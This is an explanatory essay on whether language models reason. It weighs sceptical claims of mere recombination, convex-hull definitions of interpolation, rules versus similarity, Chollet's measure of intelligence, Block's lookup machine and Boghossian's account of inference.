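Even if people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday problems, it doesn't follow that models reason, because people may not be reasoning when they answer such problems. Someone who says that 7 × 8 is 56 has usually just remembered it. A machine that has stored the same fact does the same thing, but that doesn't show that either of them reasoned. Similarly, the people who said the stew would get warmer may not have been reasoning at that moment, even if they reason when they check a proof.

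The comparison is more useful as an argument against holding models to a stricter standard than people. If a model isn't reasoning because an irrelevant word changes its answer, then many of the 142 people weren't reasoning either, a conclusion Studdiford and Lupyan consider dubious. A sceptic could accept it for those particular answers and say that people reason only some of the time. But the same might be true of models, so the sceptic can't dismiss them as a class on these grounds.

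Alternatively, the sceptic could point to something that people can do and models can't, such as correcting a wrong answer on reflection or applying modus ponens to nonsense words. That is a better argument, but it needs evidence from both people and models. The result also depends on which people and models are compared, since a frontier model looks good beside online volunteers answering short quiz questions, and a small open model looks bad beside professional mathematicians. Someone who attributes reasoning to people because of their best work should judge models by their best work too.

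## What the claim of mere recombination excludes

Sceptics often say that a model only recombines parts of its training data. Whether this claim is informative depends on what a model would have to do to disprove it, which depends on what counts as a part.

If the parts are letters, the claim of mere recombination excludes nothing anyone could write in English. There are about 10^1431 ways to fill 1,000 characters with 26 letters and spaces, and, punctuation aside, every English text of that length is one of them. Treating words as the parts excludes little more, since most original books use only words that were already in the dictionary. Logical steps have the same problem. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small, fixed set of rules, so any proof it accepts is an arrangement of steps that were available before anyone found the proof. With parts this small, the claim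 is true of the unit distance proof, but also of *Hamlet* and Euclid's *Elements*. No observation could count against it, so it gives no reason to think less of the model.

If the recombined parts are very large, such as whole passages, the claim excludes a lot but is false. It implies that a model never writes a long text that its training data did not contain. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models do write such texts and that their capacity for memorisation is limited.

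In *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, Cohn-Gordon argues that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is persuasive because it mixes two such readings. He calls it a "deepity", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word for a statement with one reading that is true but trivial and another that is false but would be momentous if true. On the trivial reading, a model produces words with probabilities that depend on earlier words, which Cohn-Gordon thinks is also true of people. On the false reading, a model can properly answer only questions it has seen before. As a counterexample, he asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence into the language of the country whose capital is Madrid, and it correctly answered in Spanish.

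That refutes the claim that models only repeat stored answers. But a sceptic can say that ChatGPT joined two very common facts to a very common kind of translation. The interesting claims lie between Cohn-Gordon's two readings, and testing any of them requires specifying how large the recombined parts are.

### Inside and outside the training examples

Some sceptics put the claim in terms of interpolation. As Millière and Buckner describe this position, models mostly succeed on cases sufficiently similar to their training examples, under "an appropriate notion of similarity", and are unreliable elsewhere. The position excludes something only once we know which notion of similarity is appropriate.

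Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used a precise geometric definition. Describe each example by *d* numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and treat it as a point in *d*-dimensional space. A new point *x* is a case of interpolation if it is a weighted average of the training points *x*₁ to *x*_N:

*x* = λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λ_N*x*_N

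where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. The points that meet this condition form the convex hull of the training data. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Any point outside the hull is a case of extrapolation.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball. As they print it, when *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the number of training points is above

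2^(*d*/2) ÷ *d*

and almost certainly falls outside if the number is below this. For *d* = 200, the threshold is 2^100 ÷ 200, or about 6.3 × 10^27 points. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would fall short by a factor of more than 10^14, even if every token counted as a separate example.

The printed threshold is far too low. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020) give the correct result in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* and credit it to Pivovarov. For a ball, the threshold is roughly *d*^(*d*/2) points, or about 10^230 in 200 dimensions. The smaller scale, 2^(*d*/2), applies instead to how many points you can draw and still expect every one to be a corner of the hull, a question addressed in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018).

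We can confirm with a short argument that the printed figure can't be right. Each training point defines a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to that point. Together the small balls cover the whole hull, and in *d* dimensions each has at most 1/2^*d* of the large ball's volume. In 200 dimensions, 6.3 × 10^27 of them cover less than one part in 10^32 of the large ball, so a new point would almost certainly fall outside the hull. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion.

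A point is outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in even one direction, and a space with 200 dimensions has a vast number of directions. Suppose shapes are round or square, red or blue, and large or small. The eight combinations are the corners of a cube, and no corner is an average of the other seven. So if a model trains on seven combinations, the eighth counts as extrapolation, even though each of its features appears in the training data.

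By this definition, image models were extrapolating both when they drew all eight missing combinations of shape and colour and when they failed to draw circles larger than any in their training data. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a task that was easy for the models from one that was very hard. Even a program that copies the answer from the most similar stored example will often be correct on inputs outside the hull, so success there doesn't show that a system has gone beyond stored cases.

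The claim that models only interpolate is therefore testable under the hull definition, and it is false. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate almost all the time and that the hull is a poor guide to how well they will perform, and they call for better geometric definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the hull to define interpolation and extrapolation, after finding no existing definition in the machine learning literature.

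### Measuring similarity inside the model

A sceptic can reply that pixels are the wrong thing to measure. The modular addition network shows why the choice of what to measure might matter. It stored each of 113 numbers as a point on a circle, using two coordinates. In those coordinates, each point lies outside the convex hull of the others, because any average of different points on a circle falls inside the circle. But if you describe each point by its angle, almost every point lies between two others.

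Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, made this reply with small networks that classified handwritten digits or photographs into ten categories. He recorded the activity of the 128 neurons in the last layer before the decision, then trained a second network to compress those 128 values into a few numbers and reconstruct the originals from them. With eight numbers, and sometimes only four, the classifier was as accurate on the reconstructed activity as on the original. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers. In this compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

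Balestriero and colleagues had also examined a trained network's activity, but without compressing it in this way. When they used 10 of its 512 dimensions, chosen at random, about 90 per cent of ImageNet test images were inside the hull. When they used 30, about 1 per cent were. They also warned that compression can create the appearance of interpolation. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the others, but when they reduced such corners to two dimensions with eight common methods, many appeared to lie among the others.

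Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly answers that worry, since his compressed numbers still contained the information the network needed to classify the images. But a network that sorts images into ten categories may not need many numbers at that stage, and he did not test language models. Sceptics may find more use in his other finding that the distance from a test image to nearby training images predicted errors better than whether the image was inside the hull, especially in the better networks.

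Measuring similarity in the model's own representation raises a deeper problem, because that representation may already depend on the reasoning to be explained. A network might arrange sums by their answers, so that 47 + 85 sits next to 66 + 66, because both make 132. Any new sum with a familiar answer would then have close neighbours, and the network could solve it by interpolation. But to put the new sum in the right place, the network must already have added the two numbers. Interpolation correctly describes the last step but leaves out the addition. The sceptic still has to explain how the network learned to arrange new cases so well.

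### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means little unless you say how they are similar. For example, 47 + 85 resembles 48 + 85 in the size of its numbers, 58 + 74 in its digits, and 66 + 66 in its answer. If any kind of similarity counts, every test problem is similar to something in the training data. A sceptic who chooses the kind of similarity after seeing the results can therefore always say that the model succeeded on problems similar to its training data and failed on the others.

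Hahn and colleagues (2003) think the best answer to this kind of criticism is to produce explicit measures of similarity and show that they account for what people do. The same would work for models. A sceptic could publish a formula for the distance between two problems, and other researchers could check whether a model's accuracy falls as the distance grows.

Psychologists had a parallel dispute about whether people apply general rules or compare new cases with old ones. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, pointed out that each account can imitate the other. A procedure for calculating similarity is itself a rule. And any rule *R* can be turned into a measure of dissimilarity *D* between two cases *x* and *y*:

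*D*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if *R*(*x*) = *R*(*y*), and 1 otherwise

If *R* is addition, two sums are similar when they have the same answer, as in the imaginary network above. Less artificial cases have the same problem. For example, the apparent rule "It is a builder if it has at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots" gives the same results as comparing an imaginary creature with a typical builder.

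Hahn and Chater thought that the distinction could still be saved. They proposed to look at how a system matches a stored representation to a new case. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" requires a strict match, and leaves out most of the animal's details. A comparison with a particular remembered dog allows a partial match, and the memory is about as detailed as the new case. These two differences give four possibilities:

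| | Stored item as detailed as the new case | Stored item more abstract than the new case |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict match** | Memory bank | Rule |
| **Partial match** | Similarity to past cases | Something like a prototype |

The memory bank is memorisation as defined in this report. The 200-entry addition table belongs with the rules, because each entry requires an exact match but applies whatever the rest of the sum is. Models that gave the usual answer to an altered riddle seem to have partially matched the riddle to a stored one. The arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B may be closest to a prototype, but they are harder to classify because each responds to an abstract property while their combined effect is a matter of degree.

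Behaviour alone can't determine which box a system belongs in. Hahn and Chater contrast the planets, which move as Newton's laws describe without containing any representation of them, with a motorist who knows and follows traffic regulations. They count a built-in procedure as a rule only if the system contains a representation of the rule. Smith and colleagues, whose criteria for rule use appeared in the previous section, count built-in procedures even without such a representation. On Hahn and Chater's view, the modular addition network might belong in none of the four boxes, because it may calculate answers without matching a stored item.

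Tenenbaum offered a different solution in a later paper, arguing that rules and similarity are both special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner adjusts the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. Suppose someone has in mind either the even numbers from 1 to 100, of which there are 50, or the powers of two, of which there are 7. You think beforehand that the even numbers are ten times as likely. The person then picks 16 at random from the set. The odds in favour of the powers of two become

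(1/10) × (50/7) ≈ 0.71

which is a probability of about 42 per cent, so you would give 22 a 58 per cent chance of belonging to the set. If the person instead picks 16, 8, 2 and 64, the odds become (1/10) × (50/7)^4, or about 260 to 1, and the chance for 22 falls below 0.4 per cent.

With one example, the learner hedges, and if there were many possible sets, its judgements would fade gradually, as judgements of similarity do. With four examples, it seems to apply a rule, though the calculation is the same. Tenenbaum allows that the distinction between similarity and rules may still be useful for describing how a real learner approximates the calculation. If he is right, a model that behaves as if it were comparing cases in one field and following rules in another needn't have learned the two fields in different ways.

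### Versions of the claim that could turn out false

A testable version of the claim has to name the parts, the operations the model can perform on them and the cases that should therefore fail. The chess experiment tested one such version, in which the model relies on familiar arrangements of pieces and should therefore break the rules more often on strange boards. Nwadike and colleagues' definition of memorisation is also testable, because it implies that success should survive only small changes in wording.

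The addition example allows a sharper test, which removes from the 10,000 two-digit sums every one that adds 7 and 8 in the left-hand column with a carry coming in. The 7 and 8 can appear in either order, and 45 right-hand pairs produce a carry, so this removes 90 sums. None of the remaining 9,910 shows directly what to do with 7, 8 and a carry, so a machine that learns the column procedure from them will have only 198 of the 200 entries.

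Now test the machine on the 90 missing sums and on random twenty-digit sums. Four accounts of what it learned make different predictions:

| Parts and operations | The 90 missing sums | Random twenty-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sums, copied | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stored sums, averaged with their neighbours | Right | Wrong |
| 198 column entries, used in order | Wrong | About 83% right |
| 198 column entries, and the rule that a carry adds one | Right | Right |

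One of the missing sums is 76 + 85. A machine can still solve it by averaging, because 72 + 85 = 157 and 80 + 85 = 165 are in the training data, and 161 is halfway between them. Averaging doesn't help with twenty-digit sums, since none of the stored sums is close. A machine with only the 198 entries has to guess at the left-hand column of 76 + 85, but it can solve any longer sum that doesn't need a missing entry. About 17 per cent of random twenty-digit sums do need one, and the machine's errors should begin in exactly the columns that need it. A machine that has learned that a carry always adds one can work out the missing entries from the result for 7 and 8 without a carry.

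All four accounts describe a machine that got its abilities from the training data, so the claim "it only recombines its training data" fits every row of the table. More specific versions of the claim can be wrong. If the machine solves both the 90 missing sums and the long ones, the first three accounts don't fully explain its abilities.

A sceptic could then say that the machine recombines smaller parts than anyone had thought. That's a legitimate reply if the sceptic also makes a new prediction about where the machine will fail. For example, a machine with the carry rule and the 198 entries should still fail in base 9. But each time the sceptic falls back on smaller parts, they concede that the machine can do more than they had claimed.

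Defining recombination as whatever fails on unfamiliar problems would be illegitimate, because then no failure could be evidence for it. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, made a similar objection to a proposal about rules and similarity. She argued that the proposal defined these processes by something psychologists had treated as a consequence of them.

Defenders of models have the same obligation. Someone who says a model has learned the general procedure for addition should either accept that frequent errors on twenty-digit sums would count against that claim or attribute the errors to a separate, testable cause, such as the length of the answer.

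### Counting what the learner was given

The table treats a machine that needed 9,910 sums in the same way as a child who needed fifty. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a measure that takes the difference into account. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over a range of tasks of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

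Skill is how well the system does after training. Priors are the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and experience is the new, relevant information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test requires beyond the simplest solution that fits the training cases. The full formula also weights each task by how much we value it.

Chollet measures every quantity except skill by the length of computer programs, as a fraction of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. If a learner's initial state supplies a tenth of that program, its priors are 0.1. Suppose two learners with those priors both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, but one needed experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The first scores 0.45 ÷ 0.3 = 1.5 and the second 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5, a difference that a test of skill alone would not show.

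A learner that recombines can score highly on this measure if it needs only a little information to become skilled at tasks that differ a lot from its training. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only valid one, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning.

For modular addition, the shortest program that fits the network's 3,830 training pairs is presumably "add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary", which also solves all the other pairs. By this measure, the task would have a generalisation difficulty of zero, and the network's success would add nothing to its score. Chollet accepts such results because he thinks that finding the simplest program consistent with known data is curve-fitting, which prepares a system only for a future that resembles the past. But finding that program can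 be hard, since the network needed thousands of passes through the training data before it generalised. The formula counts information but not the computation used in the search, although Chollet suggests that others could add a term for it.

Applying the formula to a large commercial model is much harder. Nobody has a general method for finding the shortest program for a task, so even with complete data the quantities would be estimates. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't estimate the denominator, which is the sum of the model's priors and experience. If the priors for some task are 0.05 and the experience could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the same test result can give scores that differ by a factor of more than six. Counting pretraining as prior knowledge instead of experience doesn't help, because the sum stays the same.

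Chollet calls it generally impractical to measure prior knowledge in full. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and stating what knowledge a test assumes. His own test, the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes only basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which he thinks people are born with. Each puzzle gives a few examples (3.3 on average) of how to change one coloured grid into another, and the test-taker has to apply the same change to a new grid. He kept 200 of the puzzles private.

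As with ARC-AGI-3, developers can still train a model on similar puzzles, whereas Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for. Researchers can get much closer to his conditions by training small networks themselves, because they then know every training example and can remove 90 sums to see the effect.

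## What reasoning might require beyond a correct answer

Chollet's measure accounts for the information a learner needed but not for how it gets from a question to an answer. Many philosophers think this process determines whether something is reasoning, though they disagree about which processes qualify.

### A machine that looks up every conversation

The best-known argument that it matters how an answer is produced is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side makes sense. The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A machine stores the list. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After your reply, it looks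 for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything you say for an hour, yet he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and the machine only found it. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant, but his moves aren't evidence of his own ability.

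Block rules out one kind of process but doesn't claim that all intelligent systems must work alike. He allows that Martians could think quite differently from people and still be intelligent. So could a machine, if its builders gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. He says the lookup machine's processing lacks "richness", but admits he can't say much about what richness is.

Defenders of language models usually argue that the models are far too small to work by looking up stored replies. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. He points out that a branching list with one reply to each thing you might say would be much shorter, but if you type half of the sentences, it still needs about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 replies. A model with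 a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, about 60 times too few to store even one bit for each possible opening sentence. If it responds sensibly to most of them, it must be treating many sentences alike or calculating its replies.

This shows that language models are not Block's machine, but it doesn't refute his argument. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to disprove that idea.

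A model's small size doesn't show that it has the right kind of process either. Block suggests that a machine with a fairly small stock of conversations and a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. He has in mind the tricks of an early program that played a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and giving a stock response. A sceptic could say that a language model is a huge version of this mix of stored conversations and tricks. Whether the model has the right kind of process depends on how general its tricks are, which we can't tell from its size.

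Block also imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needs no enormous list, but he thinks it only mimics your thinking. This is less convincing than his verdict on the lookup machine, because if the computer produced a pun that nobody had ever made, it would be hard to credit anyone else with thinking of it.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

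A machine that calculates its answers might still lack something that people have when they reason. Suppose you remember that it rained last night, you know that if it rained, the streets are wet, and you conclude that they are wet. In 2014 the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed that this counts as inference only if you take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. He calls this requirement the Taking Condition (quoted in Smithies, *Inference Without the Taking Condition*).

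Requiring a thinker to take the premises as support for the conclusion separates inference from association. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) describes a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what each is about, but the man doesn't treat his own enjoyment as evidence that other people suffer. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes what inference adds as some appreciation that the conclusion follows, without which the conclusion would just appear in the mind. That appreciation also helps to justify the conclusion.

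Boghossian thinks inference must also be something you can do well or badly and be held responsible for. You aren't responsible for your digestion, because you don't control it. He excludes machines on this ground, since people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning and at most blame the designers, builders or users.

A model's written steps can't show that it meets the condition, even though they often contain words like "therefore", because they may not match what the model computed. The model that added 36 and 59 described carrying a 1, but it had not done so.

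Lewis Carroll raised a difficulty for requirements like this in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. In the rain example, you accept that it rained, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. Suppose that before concluding anything, you must also accept that if both of those are true, the streets are wet. By the same reasoning, you must then accept a fourth premise, that the first three together support the conclusion. This continues without end, so you never reach the conclusion. At some point you have to move from premises to conclusion without another premise that permits the move. If people can do that, it is unclear why they need the extra state, and a machine with the rule built in could do it too.

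Boghossian answers that you have a direct impression that conclusions of this form must be true if the premises are, so you don't reach the state of taking by inference. He also argues that you can act on that state without a further inference. Similarly, a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left, and a forehand if it comes to her right, can do so without working out each time what the intention requires.

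These answers probably stop the regress, but the tennis example also helps the case for machine reasoning. If a general state can guide a particular response without further reasoning, a model might have such a state. Boghossian would then need another reason to deny that the model reasons, such as its lack of responsibility or of any impression that the conclusion follows.

People also make many inferences without reflecting. In another of Boghossian's examples, Jack is playing hide and seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He concludes that she is behind a different tree, because she wouldn't have left her bicycle by her hiding place. Jack may be too young to think about premises supporting conclusions. Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. Smithies argues that the condition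 can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

Boghossian counts Jack's inference as reasoning, and holds that in quick inferences the thinker tacitly takes the premises to support the conclusion. That is possible, but someone then has to say how to detect this tacit taking. One sign would be that Jack gives up his conclusion when he learns that somebody else moved the bicycle. Researchers could look for the same sign in a model. If they found it, Boghossian's case against machines would rest mainly on control and responsibility, neither of which determines whether the model's conclusion depended on its premises.

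A related objection is that models have no beliefs, so they can't base one belief on another. The philosopher Crispin Wright (2012) points out that people also infer from suppositions, and from claims they think are false, for example to show that a claim leads to absurdity. A lack of beliefs therefore wouldn't by itself show that models can't reason, although supposing something is also a state of mind that a model may lack.

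### Rules that work whatever the subject

Functional accounts define reasoning by the kind of step a system takes between representations, without requiring it to reflect on the step. Millière and Buckner explain these accounts using another of Shea's distinctions, between steps that depend on a particular content and steps that work for any content. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learned a step of the first kind. Modus ponens is of the second kind because it works the same way whether the premises are about rain, gostaks or anything else.

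This explains, without appealing to taking, why the gloomy man isn't reasoning. His step from fun to suffering works only for those two thoughts, whereas someone using a general rule could apply it to thoughts about any other subject.

Functional accounts differ in how much they require. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require representations built up from parts, like sentences, and logical rules that lead from truths to truths. Buckner's proposed minimum also allows map-like representations and rules of thumb, provided that they generalise, and is meant to cover animals as well as people. The piping plover, for example, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for animals it has learned are harmless. Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning, but Boghossian does not.

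The best evidence that a transformer can meet a functional standard comes from specially trained models. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Y. Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained a transformer on short programs in which variables take their values from one another. If *a* = 7, *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, the model must work out that *c* is 7. At first it relied on shallow rules tied to particular content, but it eventually learned to follow the chain whatever the variables and values were. The researchers confirmed this by altering the model's internal activity.

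The evidence on models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. The premises "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" imply that penguins can fly, which is false. Millière and Buckner cite evidence from G. Kim and colleagues (2025) that a language model can have a general circuit for arguments of this form, but that other parts of the model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. People show a similar content effect. On a functional account, such a model may therefore reason about one problem and rely on an association for another of the same form.

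Critics can object that this standard is too easy to meet, since a pocket calculator also applies one procedure to any numbers. A defender could accept that the calculator reasons about sums, or could require a system to combine general steps and use them across many subjects. Both replies are consistent, and the choice between them seems to depend on what we use the word "reasoning" for. Boghossian allows that an account of this kind may capture what people call inference in animals and machines, but he denies that it captures the notion he cares about, which concerns how well thinkers manage their beliefs.

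### Recent arguments for and against the word

Several arguments against calling what models do "reasoning" start from how models are trained. Such arguments can commit the redescription fallacy, which is to treat a training objective as a full description of the trained system. Similarly, natural selection favoured birds that left more offspring, but a bird that remembers where it hid its food is still remembering. Millière and Buckner add that people who commit the fallacy overlook later training, which rewards other things, such as helpful or correct answers. Identifying the fallacy removes one argument against models but doesn't show that they reason.

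Højer treats a model as a function from text to next-token probabilities. This description is correct, but it covers only which output goes with which input, much as Block's list does. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an input limit of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible full-length inputs. No model could store a separate answer for each, so it has to calculate the probabilities. Højer's description doesn't specify how it does this.

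Højer's stronger point is that nothing guarantees logical consistency, and he proposes ways to measure how far a model falls short. If *x* and *x*′ are two wordings of the same problem, the difference between the model's responses is

½ Σ |P(token | *x*) − P(token | *x*′)|

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after one wording and 0.80 after the other, and "no" the rest, the difference is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. If "yes" follows logically, the model also falls short of certainty by 0.05 in one case and 0.20 in the other. Højer plans to train small transformers on artificial data and see how such measures change with the logic built into the data. But he writes that the measures would show only how stable a model is, so even perfect scores would presumably not persuade him to call it reasoning.

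In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Luciano Floridi and colleagues say that a person who reasons to the best explanation proposes candidates and then weighs them against the evidence. In one of their examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A model might suggest that he slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then call slipping more plausible. Floridi and colleagues think the model produces these explanations without weighing them, and calls one more plausible because explanations written by people often end that way.

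They anticipate the objection that models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests. They reply that a student who has studied many worked solutions can also solve new problems in the same format, then fail when the format changes.

Their point about weighing evidence is easier to test because it concerns what a system does. The model can't examine the kitchen, but neither can a detective who only reads the case notes. We would judge the detective by how she responds to new facts. If she learned that the coffee was still on the table when Bob fell, she should drop the idea that he slipped on it. Researchers could make many such changes to similar stories and measure whether a model's ranking of explanations changes as it should.

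Kempt and Lavie argue that the word "reasoning" suits reasoning models. They say that these models can use their own text as a scaffold, try different routes, identify mistakes and revise. Unlike a parrot, which learns nothing from the sounds it makes, such a model can gain information from what it has just written. They regard this as a limited form of human reasoning, and propose asking whether it reaches a human level instead of whether it works the way human reasoning does. They also worry that people who think of models as parrots will underestimate them and so be more vulnerable to their risks.

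Kempt and Lavie's argument relies on the written steps helping to produce the answer. Millière and Buckner point out that when someone writes out a proof, each step is a key part of the input to the next. This isn't always true of models, as the experiments with invalid steps and rows of dots showed. Kempt and Lavie's description fits well when the text guides the answer, but otherwise they need other evidence that the model reasoned.

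Whether the title claim of *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* is true also depends on which account of reasoning you accept. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated addition gives a real sum. On a functional account, reasoning is like addition, because a system that takes the right steps is reasoning. On Boghossian's account, it is more like the storm, because copying the steps leaves out the thinker who is responsible for them.

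Millière and Buckner don't choose one account of reasoning. They think the case for reasoning in current models is tenuous on the demanding accounts, but they see growing evidence that transformers can meet the functional standard "in principle, if not in practice".

### Banning the word

When people agree on the facts but not on the conclusion, they may only be using a word differently. David Chalmers proposed a test for this in his 2011 article *Verbal Disputes*. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a claim that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

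William James's puzzle about a squirrel is a simple case. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The puzzle is whether the man goes round the squirrel. If you ban the phrase "go round", the dispute disappears, because everyone agrees that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and that he never gets behind its back.

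Quanta Magazine quotes an older version of the test from computer science. In 1976, Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they needed to show. He told them to use a name like "G0034" instead and see if they could convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

The ban on using "reasoning" for models has to cover "inference" as well. Højer prefers "inference" for what models do, but Boghossian reserves that word for responsible thinkers.

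Some disagreements shrink considerably when both words are dropped. Boghossian and Kornblith can agree about everything the plover does, and Boghossian even says he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. Højer and his opponents can agree that nothing in training guarantees consistent answers, and that a model might still give them very reliably. They would then disagree mainly about how much a guarantee matters, and human reasoning has no such guarantee either.

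Floridi and colleagues also agree with Kempt and Lavie more than their verdicts suggest. Both groups say that models learn from the written products of human thought, have no direct contact with the world and can fail in ways that people would not. They disagree about whether a model can find its own mistakes. To test this, researchers could plant an error in one step of a model's solution and ask the model to review it. They would have to count both how often it finds the error and how often it marks a correct step as wrong, since a model that marked every step as wrong would find every error.

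People could also still disagree about awareness. Boghossian can say, without using either banned word, that people have an impression that a conclusion follows and that models have none. Researchers may be able to find an internal state that tracks whether a conclusion follows, and alter it to see whether the model's answer changes. But that wouldn't show that the model experiences anything in that state. Chalmers allows that some disputes may rest on ideas too basic to restate in simpler terms, and this could be one of them.

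### What the parties still disagree about

The most practical remaining disagreement is about where models will fail. Someone who thinks a model has a general procedure should expect similar accuracy when the subject changes but the difficulty doesn't, while someone who thinks it relies on approximate retrieval should expect worse results on cases unlike its training data. The second person should also say in advance which cases those are. Linzen's remark that what matters is whether a system applies an algorithm reliably still holds under the ban. A run of correct answers isn't enough to show this, because a system can produce them without using the algorithm. Having the algorithm isn't enough either, because the models in the Tower of Hanoi tests could write a correct program for the puzzle and still make mistakes when carrying out the moves.

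Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is concerned about trust. She told Quanta Magazine that you want "the right answer for the right reason", so that you can trust a system beyond the fields where someone can check its answers. An invented example shows why a good record isn't enough. Suppose that two systems both get 99 per cent of checked cases right, and that 1 per cent of those cases are unfamiliar. One system is right 99 per cent of the time on every kind of case. The other is right on 99.9 per cent of familiar cases but only 10 per cent of unfamiliar ones, so its overall accuracy is also

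0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.99

Now use both on questions whose answers nobody can check, and suppose that 30 per cent of these are unfamiliar. The first system is still right 99 per cent of the time, but the other manages only

0.70 × 0.999 + 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ 0.73

Their records were identical, so the user could have foreseen the problem only by knowing how they work or by testing them separately on unfamiliar cases. Models' explanations may make the problem worse. Floridi and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can lead people to trust a guess as if it were knowledge.

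Where people can check the answers, the process matters less. Mitchell herself cites AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to dismiss a result because of how they got it. This view is reasonable for a proof that experts have verified, but it doesn't help with a forecast or a medical judgement that nobody can check in time. Even in mathematics, a wrong idea of how models work can hold research back. Pradeep Dasigi, a researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, suggested to Quanta that researchers who take the written chain of thought too seriously may miss better ways of getting accurate answers.

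Credit for ideas also depends on the process. Block credits the lookup machine's pun to a programmer because the programmer had already thought of it and put it on the list. By that standard, Golod and Shafarevich deserve credit for their theorem in the unit distance proof, but no earlier author deserves credit for applying it to Erdős's problem with ever more coordinates. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof also depends on where the ideas came from. If the model trained on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, some of its ideas may have been theirs. That would matter just as much whether or not one thinks the model reasons.

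Saying that an idea first appeared in a model's output is different from praising the model for it. Praise and blame raise Boghossian's requirement of responsibility again. If a model gives a doctor a bad argument for a treatment, people will ask who built the model, who tested it and who relied on it, regardless of whether the argument came from a stored answer or a general rule.
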